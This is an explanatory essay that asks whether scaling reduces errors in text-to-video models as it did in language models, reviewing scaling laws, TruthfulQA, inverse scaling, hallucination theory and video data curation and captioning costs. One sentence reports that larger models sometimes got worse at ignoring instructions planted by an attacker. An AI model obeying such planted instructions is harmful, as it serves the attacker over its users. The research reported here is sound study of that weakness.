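# Does scaling reduce unwanted behaviour in video generation models as it does in language models?

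## The claim and the terms it uses

A text-to-video model is a program that makes a short video from a written description, called a prompt. The videos often show impossible events, such as a bottle vanishing between two frames or a hand passing through a cup. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, have tried to reduce their models' mistakes in two ways. One is scaling, which means building larger models and training them on more text. The other is feedback, which means collecting judgements of a model's output and using them to correct the model. In late 2024 two papers argued that scaling is harder for video than it was for text, and that feedback therefore deserves more attention.

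### The argument and its sources

Soni, Venkataraman and colleagues (2024), in *VideoAgent*, came to the argument from robotics in October 2024. Their system generates a video of a robot doing a task and then converts the video into motor commands, so an object that disappears on screen can make the robot fail. In December, Furuta, Zen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback*, took up the way objects move when people handle them. The two introductions share a passage that is nearly the same in both, and it comes to five steps:

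1. More training data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reduced unwanted behaviour in language models.
2. Text-to-video models learn from videos with written descriptions, and writing these takes a lot of human labour.
3. Video developers have not found an architecture, meaning a design for the network, that improves with size as dependably as the one behind language models.
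4. Scaling therefore helps video less than it helped text.
5. Feedback should therefore carry more of the work.

The fourth step is inferred from what the papers say. Soni and colleagues write that scaling is more difficult for video, and Furuta and colleagues write that it is more complex. Both then turn to feedback as the other big advance in language models. This supports choosing feedback over scale only if scaling that is more difficult also brings a smaller benefit. Costly descriptions make scaling expensive, but a developer who pays for them may still find that errors fall as fast as they did in language models. The claim about architectures comes closer to supporting the argument, because a design that gains little from size will gain little however much money is spent on scaling it.

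Both papers cite *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) for the effect of scale on language models. This is a slightly odd choice, because that paper is mainly about how to split a fixed training budget between model size and text, its best model was a quarter the size of the main rival it beat, and its results on unwanted behaviour were mixed. Truthfulness improved, but toxicity hardly changed.

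Both later papers cite *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* by Yang, Walker and colleagues (February 2024) on the state of video architectures. It is a position paper that also discusses the shortage of labels. Sherry Yang is its first author and the last author of both later papers, so the support for this step is one group's earlier assessment and not an independent measurement. Yang and colleagues also wrote that the field had not yet settled on one design, which is a weaker claim than the one the later papers draw from them.

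The citation for feedback is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, which opens by observing that a bigger language model is not inherently better at doing what its user wants. They blame the training objective. Predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from following an instruction helpfully and safely, and a model can get better at the first without getting better at the second. This is in tension with the first step of the argument. If Ouyang and colleagues are right, language models needed feedback even while scaling was going well, and video developers would have the same reason to use it even if captions were free and architectures settled.

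So the conclusion can still hold if one step fails. But it also requires that somebody can judge generated videos accurately and cheaply enough for the judgements to improve a model, and none of the first four steps covers this.

In their abstract, Soni and colleagues call scaling "a partial solution" and feedback essential. This is a much weaker claim than saying that scaling fails. It is compatible with errors falling steadily as models grow, and only a demonstration that scale alone removes nearly all errors would refute it. In a later revision of their paper, Furuta and colleagues similarly say that faulty object interactions persist even in the best commercial products and are hard to resolve just by adding data and parameters.

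Other researchers looked at the same models and were more hopeful about scaling. *The Dawn of Video Generation* (2024), a survey of what video generators could do that autumn, noted that they were far behind language models in both data and parameters, which leaves room for further scaling to help. Its example is Kling, a commercial generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Version 1.5, which had more parameters and training data than version 1.0, could show a man walking up to a chair and sitting down, an interaction the earlier version failed to produce from the same prompt. One prompt cannot separate the effect of scale from that of other changes between the releases, but the example shows what a success for scaling would look like. The survey also lists feedback as a possible way to improve the models, but leaves open what kind of signal would suit video.

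*Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) has since made a case for feedback that starts from the user's task and does not depend on whether scaling falls short. It argues that someone who needs a finished video wants a system that inspects each result and then decides whether to revise the prompt, replace the take or update the generator.

### Loss and scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Suppose the next word in a sentence is "table". A model that gave "table" a probability of one half incurs a loss of 0.69, the negative natural logarithm of 0.5. A model that gave it one chance in ten incurs 2.30. The average over a large body of text that was not in the training data is the validation loss. (Hoffmann's team used the smoothed training loss as a stand-in, which is legitimate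 when a model never goes through the same text twice.)

A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model, the amount of training data or the compute, meaning the total number of calculations in training. Researchers obtain it by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 and fitted this one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

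Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The term with N is the penalty for a finite model, the term with D is the penalty for finite training, and the fit determines the values of A, B, α and β. If α were 0.5, making the model four times as large would halve the N term and leave the other two unchanged. Increasing only N or only D therefore soon yields little further reduction in loss.

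Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed budget a larger model must train on fewer tokens. The compute-optimal split between the two is the one that gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 1 billion parameters should train on about 20 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters on about 205 billion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, but warns that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed budget.

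That warning applies to the argument about video, because the formula predicts loss and contains no term for truth, toxicity or physics. Hoffmann and colleagues expected a similar trade-off between size and data in other media, and they may well be right, but a scaling law for video would not show whether bottles stop vanishing as the loss falls.

### How a video model learns from clips and captions

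The models in both 2024 papers are diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a real clip, mixes random noise into it, and has the network recover the original. For a single pixel the arithmetic looks like this. Let the pixel's true brightness be 0.8 and the random noise 0.2, and let the noise level be such that the mixture is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.87 × 0.2, or about 0.57. The network receives 0.57 and the noise level, and should output 0.8. If it outputs 0.7, the squared error is 0.01. The loss is the average of such errors over all pixels, frames, clips and noise levels. (Some networks predict the noise instead of the clean clip. Either quantity gives the other, so the task is equivalent.)

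The network can't restore a pixel from that pixel alone, so it also uses neighbouring pixels, earlier and later frames, and the caption. In doing so, it learns regularities in how things look and move. To generate a new video, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Soni and colleagues point out that a standard diffusion model needs hundreds or thousands of these steps.

Because the loss averages error over all pixels, small objects carry less weight in it than backgrounds do. If a bottle covers one per cent of the picture, an error confined to the bottle affects one per cent of the pixels in the average, while the table behind it may account for half. Yang and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why objects appear and disappear.

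A video model learns to follow text by training on clips paired with captions. Furuta and colleagues used about 160,000 samples from Something-Something-V2, a collection of videos of people handling everyday objects, with captions such as "pulling water bottle from left to right". During training, the network receives a noisy clip together with its caption. Under heavy noise, the picture hardly shows which way the bottle is moving, so the network makes smaller errors if it uses the caption. Over many clips, it comes to associate the words with the movement. At generation time, the user's prompt replaces the caption. (Both 2024 models also receive the first frame as a picture.) If the caption had mentioned only a bottle, the model would have learned nothing about the phrase "from left to right" from that pair. This is why the cost of detailed descriptions matters so much to the argument.

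Raw video contains far too many pixels for a large network to process one by one, so many models compress it and cut the result into blocks called visual tokens, each of which the network processes as a unit. If one token represents 16 by 16 pixels across 4 frames, a clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels comes to 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 tokens. Doubling the clip's length, width and height raises the total to 8,192.

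An autoregressive video model predicts its tokens in time order, much as a language model predicts words. Yang and colleagues built one for Minecraft that also represents the player's actions as tokens. A diffusion transformer is a diffusion model built on the same kind of network as language models, and it removes noise from many tokens at once. In either case, researchers can count the tokens and use the count as D in a scaling law.

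### Unwanted behaviour in text and in video

For text, Ouyang and colleagues list made-up facts, biased or toxic language and ignored instructions as unwanted behaviour. Video has rough equivalents for most of these. Made-up facts correspond to video hallucinations, which are objects or events that neither the prompt nor the preceding frames justify. In one clip from Soni and colleagues, a robot should put a banana in a colander, but the colander disappears after the second frame and the banana ends up on the table. Furuta and colleagues describe a famous commercial failure in which a plastic chair emerges from the desert. An ignored instruction often results in a static scene, with all the right objects but none of the movement that the prompt asked for. Broken physics, such as a cup that jumps into a robot's hand before the hand has closed on it, has no close equivalent in text.

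Furuta and colleagues identified five kinds of movement as hard to generate: taking something out of a box or out of view, moving one object among several, deforming soft material such as cloth, moving something in a stated direction, and falling. Their models did better on soft material and stated directions than on the other three, which tend to involve several stages, new objects or depth. In one failure, the prompt called for opening a drawer, picking up a bottle opener and putting it inside, but the video never got beyond opening the drawer.

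Some of these errors seem to have causes other than a shortage of parameters. Yang and colleagues suspect that implausible contact between objects comes partly from training videos whose frames are too far apart in time, so that the moment when the hand grips the cup is missing. If so, using a larger model or adding more footage sampled at the same rate would still leave that moment out of the training data.

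Errors are also harder to count in video than in text. A reader can check a sentence against the facts, and Ouyang and colleagues could measure invention in summaries by looking for information that was not in the source text. A video has no written claims to check. Every frame may be flawless while the error lies in the change from one frame to the next, and a viewer who is not looking for it may miss it. Picture quality is a poor guide to errors, since Furuta and colleagues found the output of several open models photorealistic yet often motionless. What counts as an error also depends on the prompt. A cup that flies into a hand is wrong in a cooking video but correct in a cartoon about a wizard. Outside special cases such as robotics, where the task either succeeds or fails, a person or another model has to watch the clip and decide, so any error rate for video is affected by that judge's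 weaknesses.

Text and video also differ in how their errors relate to the training data. Toxic language and popular misconceptions are common in web text, so a model that imitates its data well can reproduce them. Violent or sexual imagery is similar, since it can be entirely realistic. Vanishing bottles, however, hardly ever appear in training videos other than animation and edited footage, so a model that matched its data perfectly would hardly ever produce one. On this reasoning, scale should be more likely to reduce broken physics than toxic text, provided that the fall in average loss includes better predictions for the few pixels and frames where the physics goes wrong.

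## What more data and parameters did for language models

Hoffmann's team tested its scaling law by training a model called Chinchilla, and both 2024 video papers cite this test as their evidence for the benefits of scale. The team used about as much compute as its company, DeepMind, had used for an earlier model called Gopher, but gave Chinchilla a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Both models had gone through only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Neither had received feedback on its answers, so any difference in behaviour comes from pretraining.

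| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| TruthfulQA accuracy, no worked examples in the prompt | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy, ten worked examples | 43.7% | 66.7% |
| Winogender accuracy (gender bias test) | 71.4% | 78.3% |
| Toxicity score, mean | 0.081 | 0.087 |
| Toxicity score, 95th percentile | 0.230 | 0.238 |

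TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Chinchilla scored 14 points higher than Gopher without worked examples, and Hoffmann's team concluded that modelling the training text better can by itself make a model more truthful. Chinchilla also answered more ordinary factual questions correctly, scoring 67.0% on TriviaQA against Gopher's 52.8%. On Natural Questions, which come from real web searches, it still got most answers wrong, scoring 16.6% against Gopher's 10.1%.

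Toxicity did not fall. The team had each model write 25,000 passages without a prompt and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial classifier for rude or disrespectful comments likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Chinchilla's mean, median and 95th percentile scores were all slightly higher than Gopher's. The team called the difference negligible and inferred that toxicity in unprompted text is largely independent of the loss. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes Chinchilla as less affected by bias and toxicity than Gopher, which the toxicity scores don't support.

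The gender bias results are harder to interpret. Winogender tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The librarian helped the child pick out a book because she liked to encourage reading". An unbiased model would do equally well with every pronoun. Chinchilla did better than Gopher with all of them, but accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.6% for female pronouns and only from 68.0% to 71.2% for male ones, so the gap between the two widened from 3.3 points to 8.4. Both models also scored lower on sentences that contradict an occupational stereotype than on sentences that fit one. This difference shrank from 9.1 points to 5.8 with female pronouns but stayed at 17.5 with male ones. Chinchilla is clearly better at resolving pronouns, but whether it is less biased depends on which of these gaps is used to measure bias.

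### Separating data from parameters

Since Chinchilla is the smaller model, its success cannot show that adding parameters improves behaviour. The fitted formula makes this concrete. With the constants that Hoffmann's team estimated, it reads:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For Gopher, the penalties for finite size and finite training are 0.052 and 0.251, which bring the loss to about 1.99. For Chinchilla, they are 0.083 and 0.163, and the loss is about 1.94. By this estimate, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.031, while its extra training text lowers it by 0.088, almost three times as much.

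More data may not explain all of the improvement. Hoffmann's team also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the mix of text sources and the way the program splits text into tokens, and it kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In trials with smaller models, the new optimiser and the extra precision improved results by themselves. The comparison is also limited to two large training runs.

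The formula also gives the best way to split a compute budget C between model size and training data. The best model size grows in proportion to C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and α and β are the exponents on N and D. The team estimated a in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. If a is 0.5, a compute budget 100 times as large should go to a model 10 times as large, trained on 10 times as much text. The result was nearly the same on a different collection of web text (0.50) and on computer code (0.53). Kaplan and colleagues had estimated 0.73 in 2020, and Hoffmann's team attributed the difference partly to the earlier group's use of one fixed training schedule for every run. So the exponent depends on how carefully researchers tune each run as well as on the kind of data.

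An exponent of about 0.5 for video would describe how to divide compute between model size and data, but not how much more compute would reduce the loss. Suppose α and β for some video architecture were both 0.05. Then a would be exactly 0.5, but a tenfold increase in model size would reduce the size penalty by only 11%, compared with 54% at Chinchilla's α of 0.34. Determining whether video scales as well as text therefore requires comparing α and β themselves, and the loss that remains.

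*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, provides a cleaner test of parameters. DeepMind trained a family of models, from 44 million parameters up to Gopher's 280 billion, on the same text for the same number of tokens. Gopher beat the best model of up to 7.1 billion parameters by more than 25% in relative terms on 79 of 152 tasks, and showed no gain on only 16. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA improved between 1.4 billion and 280 billion parameters.

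Toxicity again followed a different pattern. Without a prompt, the larger models were no more toxic than the smaller ones. After a toxic prompt they were more toxic, apparently because larger models are better at continuing in the prompt's tone, though the effect levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. The larger models were also better at recognising toxic comments. The small models did no better than chance, while Gopher scored 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

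Increasing model size also did not consistently reduce bias. The researchers measured how strongly the models linked occupations with men or women and found no steady relation to size. Changing "was" to "is" in the test sentence could alter the score. The models predicted tweets in African American English less accurately than tweets in White-aligned English. Prediction error fell for both as the models grew, but at about the same rate, so a gap remained that the average loss would not show.

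### Falsehoods that became more common with size

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) argued in *TruthfulQA* that larger language models should give some false answers more often. A model can give a false answer because it has learned its training data badly, as when GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, answered that 1241 × 123 is 14812. Larger models should make fewer mistakes of this kind. But a model can also give a false answer because people often write it in the training data, and a larger model, which learns the data better, should be more likely to repeat it.

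To test this, they wrote 817 questions on health, law, conspiracy theories and other subjects where misconceptions are common. People judged the answers of GPT-3 at four sizes:

| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

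A human participant gave true answers to 94% of the questions and answers that were both true and informative to 87%.

The fall from 37% to 20% became well known, but the largest model gave slightly more answers that were both true and useful than the smallest did (last column of the table). An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is true. Much of the smallest model's truthfulness came from answers of little use. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, for example, it answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest model predicted seven years of bad luck.

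The choice of questions also put the largest model at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the 817 questions by discarding candidates that the 175-billion-parameter model consistently answered correctly. On the 380 unfiltered questions, its average truth score was slightly higher than the 6.7-billion-parameter model's (0.284 against 0.258), but still lower than the smallest model's (0.378).

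Even so, the evidence supports their explanation fairly well. Larger models still did worse in a multiple-choice version, where they could not give a noncommittal answer. But when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words so that a question tested an ordinary fact instead of a misconception, for example by asking about the uses of mops instead of broomsticks, truthfulness rose with size in every model family.

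This trend did not last. Lin and colleagues later added multiple-choice results for newer models, and among the largest of these, truthfulness rose with size again. The results for one family, from the AI company Anthropic, come close to a controlled experiment. Anthropic had trained these models to behave as if every conversation began with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. With this training, truthfulness rose with size among the largest models, whereas without it truthfulness fell, as it had with GPT-3. Gopher improved without this training, but DeepMind had filtered its training text more heavily for quality. The effect of size on misconceptions therefore seems to depend on the choice of training text and on what developers do after pretraining. Truthfulness also improved slowly with size. On a straight-line projection, a model trained with human feedback would need more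 than 10^20 parameters to get half the questions right, although Lin and colleagues warned against trusting a line through three points.

Larger language models can also do worse on tasks that don't involve misconceptions. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute spanned a factor of 100,000, including private models that contestants could not tune their tasks to. Of 99 submissions, 11 won prizes. In one winning task, the model has to repeat a sentence that contains a typing error, and larger models tend to correct the error. In another, it has to end a famous quotation with a different word, and larger models tend to give the original. People find these tasks trivial. The organisers think larger models rely more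 on what they memorised in pretraining and less on what the prompt asks for. A video model could ignore an instruction for the same reason, if the prompt describes something unusual and the model has seen the usual version many times in training.

This trend also partly reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance kept falling on only four tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it rose throughout. They tentatively suggest that medium-sized models are just capable enough to do an easier task contained in the real one instead, such as matching a pattern when the instruction is to break it, while large models can ignore the easier task. Adding one worked example to the prompt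 stopped the continuous decline on all four tasks that had shown it. Even where performance recovered, the largest model still scored about the same as the smallest, or worse, on several tasks.

McKenzie and colleagues also found that, as models were scaled up, they first got better and then got worse at ignoring instructions that an attacker had planted in the text. Extrapolating from small models can therefore go wrong in either direction. The same problem applies to predicting the errors of large video models from experiments on small ones.

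A contest to find failures can't show how common they are, but *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) gives a rough idea. Scale helps on average, but larger models in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families did worse than smaller ones on 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in each of several standard tests. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since the researchers picked out the problems by looking for reversals.

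### Answering instead of declining

TruthfulQA's small models often gave uninformative answers, while its large ones nearly always gave informative ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found a similar change across several model families. Later models often gave plausible but wrong answers where earlier ones had avoided the question. There was also no range of easy tasks on which the later models could be trusted completely. But the later models were both larger and more heavily trained to follow instructions, so the result cannot be attributed to size alone. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same problem in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, three leading models of 2024. These examples are anecdotal, and newer models have since replaced all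 three.

In an AlphaGalileo press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert also warns that supervision by users will not solve the problem, because people rely on the models too much and fail to recognise wrong answers. Feedback has the same weakness, since it only works if the judge notices the error.

Why would a model trained on mostly correct text make things up at all? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, answer this mathematically. They compare writing true statements with the simpler job of sorting statements into true and false. Take a list in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can sort it, by accepting a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

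error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid answers. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364 (the wrong dates). The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. If a model can only guess which birthdays are true, it sorts half the list wrongly, and the lower bound on its error rate when writing is close to 100% unless δ is large.

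Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by rescaling its probabilities. The same process that lowers the loss therefore also leads the model to invent answers where the truth follows no pattern, as with birthdays, which can't be predicted from people's names. For such arbitrary facts, the error rate is at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. This share indicates how much the data leave out, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to meet many new ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the data occur once, and the data contain a billion examples, the bound is about 19%, minus δ.

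This bound does not depend on the number of parameters and holds for any training method. More data helps if it repeats facts that were rare before, but new text also introduces people who are mentioned only once. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

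Other errors occur because a model is too weak to capture a real pattern. The paper's example is the trigram model, popular in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", which don't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half the sentences begin with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. A model that uses more of the preceding words easily avoids this error. Better models can remove such errors, and large models already rarely get often-repeated facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday.

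Kalai and colleagues do not think that hallucination is inevitable. A model can escape the bound by saying "I don't know", although this increases δ. Teaching it to do so is part of post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, including feedback. But developers compete on benchmarks, and nine of the ten that the paper examined gave no credit for saying "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse and sometimes scores better. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

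### Size and post-training in recent measurements

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with coding requests that no programmer could fulfil. Some asked for things that theory rules out. Models with up to 7 billion parameters produced bogus code for 84% of these requests, compared with 49% for models of 14 to 32 billion parameters and 32% for those of 80 billion or more. Other requests named software packages that sounded real but did not exist. In the two hardest groups of these, even the largest models invented something for 85% of the prompts. Kalai and colleagues would roughly predict this difference, since theoretical limits follow rules that a model can learn, while the existence of a package is an arbitrary fact.

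But the size groups mix models from different developers, so post-training may explain part of the decline. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a fairer comparison because they share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Both hallucinated on 46% of all prompts. The larger model hallucinated slightly less on theoretical limits (26% against 30%) but not on plausible names (80% against 79%). One pair of models is limited evidence, but it suggests that size alone reduces hallucination less than the comparison across groups implies.

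Models of roughly the same size can hallucinate at very different rates. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models to describe people, places and other entities. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. The whole difference is due to how often they declined to answer, since Llama declined 31% of the time and Gemma less than 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which keeps the hallucination rate down but makes a model less useful.

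Letting a model reason for longer before it answers also uses more compute, and it mostly affects the same tendency. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) examined questions on which longer reasoning removed a hallucination. On one factual test, Grok-3 mini, a model from xAI, declined to answer in 93.1% of these cases, so it recalled the right fact in very few of them. On other tests, longer reasoning led models to attempt questions they had previously declined, and many of the new answers were wrong.

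Post-training can also do harm by making models memorize their own hallucinations, as *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) describes. One check used 39 multiple-choice questions that offered both the correct answer and the model's earlier hallucination. Before the extra training, the model chose the correct answer 27 times and the hallucination 8 times. After one pass through the training data, the counts were 15 and 14. The sample is small, but it shows that training on a model's own output can reinforce an error.

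The premise that scale reduces unwanted behaviour in language models is therefore true of only some kinds. Scale reduced errors on well-covered facts and on problems that follow a learnable rule. It did little to reduce errors on facts that appear only once in the training text, and it did not make models less toxic. Its effect on popular misconceptions and gender bias varied with the training text, the test and the post-training. Post-training was mostly responsible where models learned to admit ignorance or stopped repeating popular myths, and Ouyang and colleagues also relied on human feedback to reduce toxic language.

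This record is another reason to expect scale to reduce broken physics in video. Falling objects and solid surfaces appear in very many clips and follow the same rules in all of them, so a model that gets them wrong is more like the trigram model than like a model asked for an obscure birthday. The exact look of a rarely filmed street is closer to the birthday, and a larger model will probably still invent it. A video generator also has no good equivalent of "I don't know". Unless it refuses the whole prompt, it has to fill every frame, so developers cannot reduce its hallucinations by training it to leave out details it has not learned.

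## What labelled video costs and which labels are scarce

Training a language model to predict the next word requires no labels, because the text itself contains the answer. Developers can train on a web page without anyone first describing it.

Video also provides its own training targets, whether the model learns to remove noise from a clip or predict what comes next. The generator in *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on models for robots and vehicles, learns by reconstructing images, video, sound and actions, without explicit annotations as targets.

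Labels give the model something to condition on. Yang and colleagues write p(x | c) for the probability of a video x given a condition c. If c is a caption, the model learns to follow text. If c is the current frame plus a robot command, it learns what the command does. If c is empty, the model can still learn how things look and move, but a user can't steer it. The model learns to generate the video in every case, so unlabelled footage is still useful.

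This limits what the second step of the 2024 argument can explain. A shortage of captions would be a good explanation for why a model fails to follow instructions, but a much weaker one for why bottles vanish in its videos, because uncaptioned footage also shows that bottles persist.

### Captions, actions and physical state

Video labels are of three kinds, which differ greatly in cost. A caption describes a clip in words, and anyone who can see the clip can write one, even years later. An action label gives the control input that produced a change on screen, such as a key press or a robot command, and somebody normally has to record it as it happens. A label of physical state or correctness gives facts such as an object's position, the force of a grip or whether a task succeeded, only some of which are visible in the video.

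*Video Generators are Robot Policies* (Liang, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2025) shows what it takes to record less visible labels. For the real-world tests, a person performed each task 200 times with a handheld copy of the robot's gripper. Thirty times a second, the setup recorded the gripper's position with one camera, how far the jaws had opened with printed markers, and the gripping force with a load cell, a reading that can't be added to an ordinary kitchen video afterwards.

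Yang and colleagues complain about the coverage of video data as well as its labels. People upload what others want to watch, so the internet has few videos of water flowing for hours, which a model of fluid dynamics would need, and few of a particular robot arm folding clothes. Better captioning can't supply this missing footage. Web text has less of this problem because it usually includes material close to whatever task a developer has in mind.

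They give two examples of missing labels. MineDojo, which has more than 300,000 hours of people playing Minecraft, includes transcripts of what the players said but no record of which keys they pressed. In what was then the largest open robotics dataset, many recordings have no description of the task, or only a generic one such as "interact with any object". Both gaps are real, but they concern game actions and a specialised field in which the exact task matters, not the ordinary footage that makes up most of a text-to-video model's training data. The complaint therefore applies more to the work of Soni and colleagues, who generate robot videos, than to text-to-video models in general.

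### From raw footage to training clips

Developers rarely disclose how they prepare video training data. *VidaForge* (2026), which presents open software for this task, found that the technical reports on many leading models describe it briefly or not at all. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its Cosmos-Predict2.5 models, gives one of the fuller accounts.

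The first step is to collect the video. NVIDIA gathered over 200 million videos, or 35 million hours, from proprietary datasets and open internet platforms. That is about 4,000 years of footage, while Yang and colleagues estimate that YouTube alone has more than 10,000 years. *Wan* (2025), the report on Alibaba's open video models, describes a dataset of billions of images and videos, on the order of a trillion tokens. The language model Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, but the two counts are hardly comparable because a video token represents a block of pixels rather than a piece of a word.

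Developers who have footage do not always have the right to share it. *Sekai2* (2026), a dataset for models of explorable worlds, contains 119 hours of processed panoramic video, but its developers can release only about 20 hours because of licences and distribution agreements. *VidaForge* comes with a public dataset of 3.14 million clips under a permissive licence, but its developers warn that third-party rights may restrict reuse. These limits affect academic groups most, because they depend on public datasets.

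Next, software cuts each video into continuous shots. This matters for the errors at issue here because everything on screen can vanish at a cut, and training across cuts regularly exposes a model to such disappearances. The pipeline in *Hy-Nomas* (2026), another project on interactive worlds, first divides videos into five-minute segments and then splits them wherever a detector finds a change of shot. Its developers tuned the detector on high-quality annotations for difficult cases, so even this step requires some labelling. NVIDIA also trims black borders and discards clips shorter than 5 seconds, which left it with over 6 billion clips of 5 to 60 seconds.

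Filtering then removes most of the clips. NVIDIA's filters score each clip for aesthetic quality and motion, and detect overlaid text, technical distortion and oddities such as a video within a video. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text, makes the last check because it costs the most to run. The team also excluded video games, cartoons and other footage with unrealistic physics, and removed clips that closely resembled others. About 4% of the clips, some 200 million, survived. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes the previous generation of NVIDIA's models, for which the company processed 20 million hours of video and kept 30% of the clips.

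Other developers discard less:

| Source | Clips before filtering | Clips kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* | over 6 billion | about 200 million | about 4% |
| *Sekai2* (new footage, main branch) | 173,303 | 74,603 | 43% |
| *VidaForge* (training study) | 716,000 | 352,000 | 49% |

Many of the rules are simple thresholds. *AlayaWorld* (2026) accepts a clip only if it has at least 720 lines of resolution, lasts at least 3 seconds, runs at 24 to 65 frames per second and passes every other test. The minimum frame rate is relevant because Yang and colleagues suspect that widely spaced frames miss the moment when a hand grips a cup. At 24 frames per second, frames are about 42 milliseconds apart, though a developer can still lose the moment by skipping frames later.

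Alibaba's first round of filters removed about half of its data. One filter is a classifier for sexual and other inappropriate material. It addresses the source of harmful output in the training data, whereas scaling did little to reduce toxicity in language models. Another filter removes AI-generated images, because the team found that even a share below 10% could noticeably degrade the model. If that is right, clean footage may become harder to collect as generated images and videos spread online.

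People still label a sample of the clips at this stage. Alibaba's team sorted its data into 100 clusters and had people score examples from each for visual quality, from 1 to 5. It then trained a model on these scores to rate everything else. The clustering keeps rare subjects from disappearing when the team selects clips.

A high rejection rate partly reflects how much video a developer can discard and still have enough, so it doesn't necessarily mean that usable video is scarce. *VidaForge* tested the effect of filtering by training a small version of Alibaba's model from scratch on different selections from the same pool, with three runs for each and about 580,000 clips processed per run. Models trained on one pass through a mixture of accepted and rejected clips scored 60.6 on VBench, a set of automatic tests for generated video. Two passes through half as many clips, all of them accepted,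 gave a score of 59.7, and two passes through rejected clips gave 59.4. The mixture beat the accepted clips in all three runs, even though the accepted clips gave a lower validation loss. The differences are small, and the models were at such an early stage that they could not yet consistently produce coherent video, so strict filtering may well help later in training. Still, a developer short of data could probably relax the filters before paying for new footage.

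### What 100 million captions cost

After filtering, NVIDIA divides each remaining clip into 5-second windows and has a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model describe each window at three lengths. NVIDIA instructs the model to cover the main object, its motion and the key details of the scene. This recaptioning replaces the human labour described in the 2024 papers.

If a developer wants captions for 100 million clips, and a person paid $15 an hour needs one minute for each, the work takes roughly 1.67 million hours and costs $25 million, or 25 cents per clip. The title of the report on Open-Sora 2.0, a video generator from 2025, puts its training cost at $200,000. Paying people to caption clips on this scale could easily cost more than training a video generator.

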